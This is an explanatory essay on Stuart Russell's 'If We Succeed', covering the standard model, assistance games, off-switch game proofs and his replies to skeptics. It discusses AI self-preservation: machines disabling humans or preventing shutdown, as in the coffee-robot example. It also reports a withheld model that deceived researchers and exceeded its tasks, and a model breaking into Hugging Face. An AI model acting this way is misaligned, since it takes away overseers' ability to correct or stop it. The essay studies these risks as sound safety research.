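# Stuart Russell's "If We Succeed" and the case against giving AI fixed objectives

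## What does "If We Succeed" argue?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. His essay "If We Succeed" appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, a journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue's editor, Manyika (2022), notes in *Getting AI Right* that its twenty-five essays made up the journal's first volume on AI since 1988.

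In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that AI researchers have defined their goal wrongly. They build machines to optimize an objective that people write down in advance, which works while the machines are weak or their surroundings are simple. Once machines can do most of what people can do, an error in the objective becomes dangerous, because the machines will be very good at achieving it as written. Russell would rather have machines that pursue people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are.

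### The standard model

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, companies and thermostats. An agent's objective is whatever it acts to bring about. A utility function or reward function expresses the objective in numbers by giving higher scores to better outcomes, or to better steps along the way.

Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they compare actions by expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. For example, a fast route to the airport might have a 90 percent chance of arriving on time (worth 100) and a 10 percent chance of missing the flight (worth −500). Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. A slow route that is sure to arrive on time is worth 80, because it wastes an hour, so it is the better choice.

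Russell traces this account of rational action back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the ends as given. Antoine Arnauld added the weighting by probability in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in the eighteenth. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. (One condition is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.)

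The founders of AI adopted the idea. They defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, which people supply. Russell calls this the standard model and gives two main instances of it.

- A planner works in a world without chance. Its designers give it a cost function, which puts a price on each action, and a goal criterion, which tells it when it has finished. It then searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Route-finding for satellite navigation works like this.
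- A reinforcement learner works in a world with chance. Its designers give it a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By trial and error it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that makes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

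In both cases, people fix the function before the machine starts, and nothing the machine observes afterwards can change it. Fields outside AI follow the same pattern. Control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize utility or welfare. The approach has worked in problems such as Go, where winning is the whole objective and the rules define it exactly.

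### From a wrong objective to a loss of control

Russell does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. General-purpose AI is possible, and the incentives to build it are huge.
2. People cannot specify objectives for the real world completely and correctly.
3. A capable machine pursues the objective it has, whatever its makers had in mind, and may act preemptively to secure it.
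4. So people who build such machines on the standard model may lose control of them.

In "If We Succeed", general-purpose AI means systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where people, alone or in groups, can perform well. Russell argues only briefly that such systems are possible. He sees no fundamental obstacle, and he asks what evidence could ever show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That question moves the burden of proof to people who think general-purpose AI is impossible, but those who think the brain is a physical system will find it hard to move it back.

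For the incentives he offers a calculation. Suppose general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth, sustainably, a living standard that would pass as respectable in a rich country. Russell sets "respectable", somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, at the 88th percentile in the United States. World GDP would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion. A gain that recurs every year needs discounting before anyone can add it up, and at 5 percent next year's $674 trillion is worth 674 / 1.05 = $642 trillion today, the following year's is worth 674 / 1.05² = $611 trillion, and so on. The endless sum comes to

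(750 − 76) / 0.05 = 13,480,

in trillions of dollars, or about $13.5 quadrillion. If the technology arrives gradually, over ten or twenty years, Russell puts the value at $9.4 or $6.8 quadrillion.

Russell assumes no new inventions, only machines that apply existing ones more widely and more cheaply. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010 and needed railways, electricity and computers. His estimate is still generous, because it treats the gain as permanent and counts the benefit to the whole world, which is far more than any investor could collect. But a thousandth of it is still $13.5 trillion, so the economic incentive would be enormous even if the estimate were far too high.

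The essay's argument rests mainly on the claim that people cannot write down their objectives. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes Russell's reasoning: nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. In the *Daedalus* essay he illustrates this with the genie who grants three wishes, the last of which is always used to undo the first two. In October 2026 he used King Midas instead, in the interview behind The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food, his drink and his family. His wish was clear, but it left out exceptions that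 he hadn't thought of and would have considered too obvious to mention.

The same interview explains why the problem went unnoticed for so long. A robot that can only roll around a laboratory can safely take orders such as "go to the elevator" or "bring the visitor here", because its makers can foresee nearly everything it might do. When a machine can act in more ways, there are more things its makers forget to rule out.

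Russell argues that people could lose control even if they noticed a bad objective and tried to fix it. On the standard model, power is the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. A sufficiently capable machine would foresee that people might interfere and would take steps beforehand. Those steps could include protecting itself from being switched off, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. Russell thinks Alan Turing had this in mind when he predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage "take control". The argument doesn't require machines to become conscious and form purposes of their own, because people give them their objectives.

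Most of these premises are empirical. They concern whether general-purpose AI is feasible, how strong the incentives are, whether anyone can write a complete objective, and how capable a machine must be before preemptive steps succeed. The claim that a machine pursues the objective it has is true by definition of a perfect optimizer, but it is an empirical question whether the systems that companies train behave like optimizers of the function their designers wrote.

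Russell also states his conclusion at two different strengths. The stronger claim is that the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable". The weaker claim is that deploying machines with fixed objectives is irrational when there is a "significant possibility" that those objectives diverge from ours. The stronger claim is a prediction that requires every premise to hold with high probability, while the weaker one is advice that requires much less. If deployment brings a gain G when the objective is right and a loss L when it is wrong, and the chance of its being wrong is p, then holding back is better whenever pL is greater than (1 − p)G. At p = 1 percent, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. A permanent loss of control could plausibly be that bad, even compared with a gain of $13.5 quadrillion. A reader who finds "almost inevitable" overstated can therefore still accept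 the advice.

### Machines that do not know the objective

As an alternative to fixed objectives, Russell proposes that machines should pursue our objectives, should not assume that they know them, and should learn about them from what people do. "Objectives" here means a person's preferences, which rank possible futures and gambles over them. The evidence for these preferences is human behavior, defined very broadly to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and the objects and institutions that people have built.

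Russell concedes that uncertainty about preferences makes no difference if the machine can never learn more about them. Suppose a machine must choose between two treatments for a patient and, as far as it can tell, the patient is equally likely to value the first at 10 and the second at 0, or the reverse. Each treatment is then worth 5 on average, and without more information the machine may as well treat those averages as a fixed objective. But if it can ask the patient, it can get 10 in either case, and a machine with the averages as its fixed objective would have no reason to ask. For Russell, the main difference between the two models is that in his, information about preferences keeps flowing from people to machines while the machines are running. The standard model is the special case in which people can specify everything relevant beforehand, as they can in Go.

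Russell and his colleagues have formalized the idea as "assistance games", in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. He cites theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, such a machine will let people switch it off. He also acknowledges open problems, including that people act irrationally, disagree with each other and change their minds.

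### Three forecasts after four years

Russell surrounds the argument with predictions about the technology, and these have aged less well than the argument.

Russell wrote that general-purpose AI was not close. He endorsed a 1977 remark by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that it would take "five to 500 years", and said that this was still true. Read literally, and counted from when Russell wrote, that puts the earliest date in 2027, and a range so wide is hard to refute. But few informed people would now say that general-purpose AI is "not close". Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer of 2026. In a November interview, published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence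 powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. That is one person's estimate, but Christiano is a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

Russell's own outlook has also changed. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports a podcast conversation with Russell from around the time an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Russell distinguishes the point at which people no longer have a say from an earlier one, when the time left before that happens is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think the earlier point has passed. The article's headline goes further than his quoted words.

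The forecast about scale is harder to judge. Russell thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data and computing power would be enough. He noted that language models already read thousands of times more text than any person, yet their understanding was still brittle and often parrot-like. He expected the field to need conceptual breakthroughs, for instance in making decisions over long periods. Since then, investment and computing power have grown enormously and capabilities have risen sharply, which counts against him. But developers did more than enlarge the old models. According to Gardels, Russell now traces a line from deep learning through large language models to reasoning models, which "in principle, have no formal limits" and which developers train with verified rewards (rewards for answers that a program can check). It is partly a matter of taste whether this is the kind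 of breakthrough he had in mind or an old method applied at great scale. Either way, the brittleness he described was a much smaller barrier than he supposed.

His third forecast was that within a decade AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning, in which one neural network learns the whole path from raw input to output, toward modular systems built on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would then serve mainly to connect these systems to raw perception. Russell said this view was far from universally shared and gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example of the modular approach. The forecast could still come true, since the decade runs to 2032, but so far the most advanced systems have moved the other way, as his own account of the path to reasoning models implies.

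Russell's argument about the danger requires only that general-purpose AI arrive at some point, by some method. An earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. Training on verified rewards is, if anything, a pure form of the standard model, since people write a rule that assigns reward and the machine learns to collect it. His proposed remedy depends more on how AI is built. It is fairly clear what it would mean to put explicit uncertainty about human preferences into a system made of well-defined parts that reason with probabilities, but much less clear for a single large network whose inner workings nobody designed. If the field keeps relying on such networks, Russell's alternative becomes harder to build.

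### Enforcement and certification

Russell would still worry even if the technical problem were completely solved. In 2022 he was moderately hopeful about getting agreement. Researchers would first have to settle on designs, and regulators could then write standards around them. Companies would have reason to go along, because one firm's failure would damage the whole industry. He was "less sanguine" about enforcement, since a future Dr. Evil could remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system anyway. Russell compares this to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate, and recalls that in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune* the answer is to ban intelligent machines altogether. He also fears that people, to avoid effort, will gradually hand over the running of civilization until they can no longer do without the machines.

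On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Russell's argument would lead us to expect this behavior from a capable system with a faulty objective. But a system that had picked up a goal nobody specified would behave in much the same way, so the test results support Russell's worry more than his diagnosis of the cause.

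Russell told The Information, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA, he also said that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want and then help us get it, which he considers unattainable. He also doesn't think of alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run. The 2022 essay takes the same position. It argues that a machine that learns about human preferences as it goes never needs to be perfectly aligned, provided it knows that it is not.

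Russell now asks more of governments. In 2022 he called the momentum behind AI apparently "unstoppable". Four years later, in a *Guardian* article that InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarizes, he wrote that humanity has the right to stop the technology if it becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have already spent. He wants mandatory certification before release, as with passenger aircraft. A new airliner flies only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Amodei proposes slowing the pace of progress so that work on risks can keep up. Russell objects that a safety requirement should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. He grants that their positions are closer than this suggests, since Amodei also wants models above a given level of capability to be certified as meeting safety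 criteria.

Russell puts the tolerable risk of losing control of superintelligent systems at about one in 100 million per year. He says some company leaders estimate the actual risk at one in ten or one in five. (Those estimates have no time span, so the comparison is inexact, but no choice of span would close the gap.) Aircraft makers can support numbers as small as Russell's with long records of tests and failures. AI developers have no similar records, and by Russell's account in Gardels, people inside the companies admit that they do not know how to solve the control problem. Applied strictly, his standard would probably keep the most capable systems off the market until someone solves that problem. It would bind companies that want to sell a product, but not malicious actors, who would not seek certification.

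## How does an assistance game work, and when does the machine defer?

In 2016 Russell and three colleagues introduced assistance games under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games the human and the machine share a reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. In the cooperative version, the human knows that the machine is learning. Russell notes that the human may therefore try to teach it, and that the machine can then treat the human's actions as lessons and not just as examples of the task done well.

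### The rules of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

- states s, which describe the environment that both players act in;
- actions aH for the human and aR for the machine;
- reward parameters θ, which encode what the human wants (in a programming task, θ could be the tests that the finished code must pass);
- a reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ), which gives both players the same number at each step;
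- a prior, meaning the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ;
- a discount factor γ.

At each step both players act, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The human chooses actions knowing s and θ. The machine never sees θ, so it has to choose on the basis of the states and actions so far. Both players try to maximize the same expected discounted return,

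E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where the average E covers both the chance events in the environment and the possible values of θ.

The machine learns about θ from the human's actions, using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with two goals equally likely, and the human does something three times as likely under goal A as under goal B. The probability of A rises from 1/2 to 3/4. To make this update, the machine needs a model of how people with each goal behave, and much of the research described below examines what happens when that model is crude.

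The point about the patient and the two treatments holds for assistance games in general. To evaluate an action, the machine multiplies the reward under each θ by the probability p(θ) and adds the results. If p(θ) never changes, that sum is a fixed reward function, and a machine built on the standard model could use it and behave identically. But if the human's behavior changes p(θ) along the way, the initial average leaves out the value of learning about θ, which can also give the machine a reason to let someone stop it.

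### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once without consulting the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action, which the human then either allows or prevents by switching the machine off.

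A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Define the expected gain and the expected loss as

G = E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0) and L = E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0).

Acting at once yields G − L, because the machine gets the good cases and the bad ones. Deferring yields G, because the human filters out the bad ones. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Its advantage over the better of the two is

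Δ = min{G, L},

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that U could have either sign.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then G = 7 and L = 6. Acting yields 1, switching off yields 0 and deferring yields 7, so Δ = 6.

That advantage exists only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning rather than a person stopped the machine 30 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine gains nothing by deferring if it models the human as one more random event. To benefit, it has to treat the human pressing the switch as evidence that the action was bad.

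### The three results in Russell's essay

In the *Daedalus* essay, Russell lists three results about assistance games. One is that a machine that solves the game has nonnegative value to humans, under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of preferences that the prior treats as possible. This guarantee is modest, since a machine that did nothing would also meet it. However, a capable optimizer with a wrong fixed objective may not.

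According to the off-switch result, a machine that is uncertain about the human's preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let itself be switched off. Russell adds that "in general" it will defer to human control. The theorem assumes that the human is rational, but the essay doesn't mention this condition here, which makes "in general" too strong.

The machine will also generally be "minimally invasive", meaning that it helps while avoiding changes to things whose value it does not know. For example, a machine that knows you want coffee but not how you feel about the vase on the counter would reach around the vase. Russell writes that even a machine with no knowledge of human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give the human more options.

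### Humans who make mistakes

If the human correctly judges the earlier action, worth +10 or −20, with probability q, deferring has an expected value of 7q − 6(1 − q) = 13q − 6. This is higher than the expected value of acting, which is 1, only if q is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54. Most supervisors would be accurate enough to meet that threshold.

The threshold rises quickly as the machine becomes more confident. In general, q must exceed the larger of G and L, divided by G + L. If the machine is 99 percent sure the action is worth +10, then G = 9.9 and L = 0.2, and the human must be right more than 98 percent of the time. If the machine is completely sure, L is 0 and the threshold is 1, so any chance of human error is a reason not to defer.

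*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the value of deferring for any distribution over U and allows the human's accuracy to differ between good and bad actions. This difference matters when a supervisor approves everything, because that supervisor is right about every good action and wrong about every bad one. In our example, deferring to such a supervisor yields 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting alone, so the machine gains nothing by asking.

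A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people are more likely to slip when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). At β near 0 this person is nearly always right, and at very large β the decision is close to a coin toss. With β = 10, our human allows the good action 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time, so deferring yields about 4.4. With β = 100 the figures are 52 and 45 percent, deferring yields about 0.97, and the machine does slightly better by acting. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

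Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human is responsive, and less when it expects the action to be clearly good or clearly bad. Sometimes we would want it not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

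In calculations with a population of imagined customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine uncertain about everything. The loss in usefulness was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

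These models start from a ready-made distribution over U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead have the machine learn the human's preferences from a set of choices. They prove that a machine with no uncertainty never defers to an error-prone human. An uncertain machine may still not defer if it judges the human too unreliable. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the preferences, but it sometimes did with each of three methods that tracked uncertainty.

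They conclude that designers should avoid models, such as ordinary neural networks, that give no measure of uncertainty. This advice is more about how a network represents preferences than about whether to use one, because a network can also output probabilities.

Asking also takes time and attention, which can reduce the payoff. In the original example Δ is 6, so deferring to a rational human is worthwhile as long as asking reduces the payoff by less than 6. At 99 percent confidence, Δ is 0.2, and so is this limit. Benavoli and colleagues show that once communication reduces the payoff, a machine with no uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational human.

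Some apparent mistakes come from the way researchers collect preferences. People who rate language model outputs usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they find the two impossible to compare, and they may pick differently next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that such people look irrational to the machine, which weakens its reason to defer. As a different safeguard for shutdown, they propose that an instruction to shut down take strict priority over the task, however valuable the task is.

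### When the machine knows things the human does not

In the games so far, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption but keep the human rational. In their main example a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

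| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average payoff from running the code is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user who knows this policy can infer from the question that the code is modern, and will agree only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best machine acts without asking half the time, even when the human is perfectly rational.

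Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks when the user knows only whether the version is 1 or 2, but asks about only one type of code when the user knows the exact version. The user can then infer the type from being asked and, knowing the exact version, rule out the one disastrous combination. Letting the machine send a limited number of messages can also make it ask less.

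In both file-deletion examples, the human benefits when the machine acts without asking, because the machine is maximizing the human's own payoff. But an observer could not easily tell whether the machine had good private information or a bad objective. The theory therefore provides the least assurance of deference for machines that know much more than their supervisors, which are the machines that worry Russell.

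### A building assistant in Minecraft

Applying assistance games to longer tasks is hard because the machine has to plan while keeping track of many possible goals. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer, while theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their experiment, a human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten types of block (counting air). Only the human can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

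A standard trial-and-error algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built about 7 percent of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting.

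AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by searching a tree of simulated moves for good ones. This search requires the result and value of each move. In Minecraft, both depend on a house blueprint that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore predicts the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, along with the human's next action. The search uses these predictions to estimate rewards and simulate what happens next.

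Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of modeling the players. Models that assumed people act nearly optimally predicted real behavior badly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial systems. One worked like autocomplete, acting when it could confidently predict what the human would do. For the other, they trained the autocomplete model further to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated human, the results were:

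| Assistant | Human actions needed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The teams completed about 90 to 93 percent of the house in every case, so AssistanceZero reduced the human's work without leaving more of the house unfinished.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

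Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A model can get high ratings by fooling the raters, and it has little reason to ask what a user meant if each answer is rated on its own. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the human actually wants, so fooling the human doesn't raise it. However, developers have to be able to compute that score during training. In Minecraft they can use the blueprint, but nobody has a comparable specification of human preferences in general.

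The experiment used imitation, the stage that comes before RLHF, as a substitute for a full RLHF system. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually involves one agent, and that raters would struggle to judge single actions such as moving left. The recordings of the expert assistant came from only nine sessions, so the poor rating of the imitation-trained version is weak evidence about RLHF at its best. The study measured helpfulness and had no off switch. Learning from a broken block is a mild kind of deference, and the assistant had no reason to resist it.

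### Guarantees and quick corrections

Two papers from July 2026 address how hard assistance games are to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game repeated over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The number of strategies grows exponentially. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies.

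The paper gives the first learning algorithms for such games that provably run in reasonable time. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every game, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The shortfall below 63 percent shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, or as 1/√T if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth without a code and a hundredth with one.

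This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier. The guarantee also requires both the human and the assistant to follow prescribed algorithms, and the assistant to observe the reward after every round. That is more feedback than a machine would get from human behavior alone.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe games that are easy to solve because a single human action can reveal the goal without setting back the task. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are in place and two remain. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot initially assigns A a probability of only 0.2.

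A literal-minded robot interprets each move as if the human were working alone. On that reading, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. The probability of A therefore rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it. Whenever this robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in B, a human who wants A has no move that can prevent the mistake.

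A robot that expects the human to be communicating does better. Someone who wanted B would place a block on top, which clearly points to B, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games with this structure, the robot identifies the goal this way after one move, however confident it was in the wrong goal, provided that the human is close to perfectly rational. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the human can redirect it in time. They tested this by calculation with two shapes and no human participants. A real person who placed the block at the side without meaning anything by it would mislead the robot.

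## How does Russell answer researchers who dismiss the danger?

Russell answered individual skeptics before he wrote "If We Succeed," which does not answer any by name. He did so chiefly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in an *IEEE Spectrum* article drawn from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. In 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to one critic, and in September 2019 he argued with several well-known researchers on Facebook. He wins most of these exchanges on logic, but it is harder to say how well that logic describes the machines that companies build.

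### Too early to worry

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He cited a survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. On his behalf, the professional association AAAI asked 193 of its fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a mind far better than the best human minds in almost every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 percent of the respondents as supporting his view.

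In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni's survey had no question about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" even though he thought the risk was serious. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should ignore climate change too. They also cited a survey that did include a question about danger, which Bostrom sent to the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or be an existential catastrophe.

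That figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but Etzioni had no figure on danger at all. The first ten years have passed without superintelligence, as his respondents predicted. The 25-year mark falls in 2041, and few people would now call that unforeseeable.

Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a defense would take. He adds that a closer Mars analogy would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

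The asteroid reply works only if early work is useful. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then led AI research at Facebook, doubted this in the 2019 debate. He wrote that researchers were "arguing about the sex of angels" until they had some idea how to design an autonomous and intelligent machine. Russell replied that his own objection applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, whatever method it uses. LeCun's position was reasonable in 2019, and better than Ng's, but AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own.

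### The off switch and the culture of safety

According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". He answers, as he does in "If We Succeed", that a superintelligent machine would act to prevent this before we could try. He writes that we can no more switch it off than beat the Go program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares".

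The comparison suits a machine that outplays people at everything. Less capable machines will come first, and the switch will work on them. Russell's reply therefore shows that people can't rely on the switch indefinitely, which is a good deal less than showing that it is useless. (In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to leave the switch alone, but only while it is uncertain what people want.)

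The psychologist Steven Pinker expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove the serious risks. Russell notes that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He says that when it does work, it is because people point out how things could fail and then prevent those failures. He adds that accidents also deprive us of a technology's benefits. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the warnings to stop, but it doesn't refute the milder prediction that engineers who heed the warnings will succeed, which Russell himself hopes will happen.

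### The coffee robot

Pinker and LeCun both argue that machines will not seek survival or power unless someone builds that desire into them. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence was a route to dominance in our evolution as primates, so we tend to confuse the two. Orangutans are intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct.

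LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell offered a toy Markov decision process, a model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. In his example, a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

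Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is ε. The robot can expect 1 − ε if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore part of the best plan whenever ε is above zero, although nothing in the problem refers to survival, power or hatred.

Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot refutes the claim that self-protection appears only if someone builds it in, but a single counterexample doesn't show how common such cases are. The example also assumes that the robot cares about nothing except coffee, knows what its off switch does and plans perfectly.

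Russell said the robot would press the button "however small" the chance of being switched off. This is true only if pressing it doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If pressing takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot presses only when the chance of being switched off is above 1 percent.

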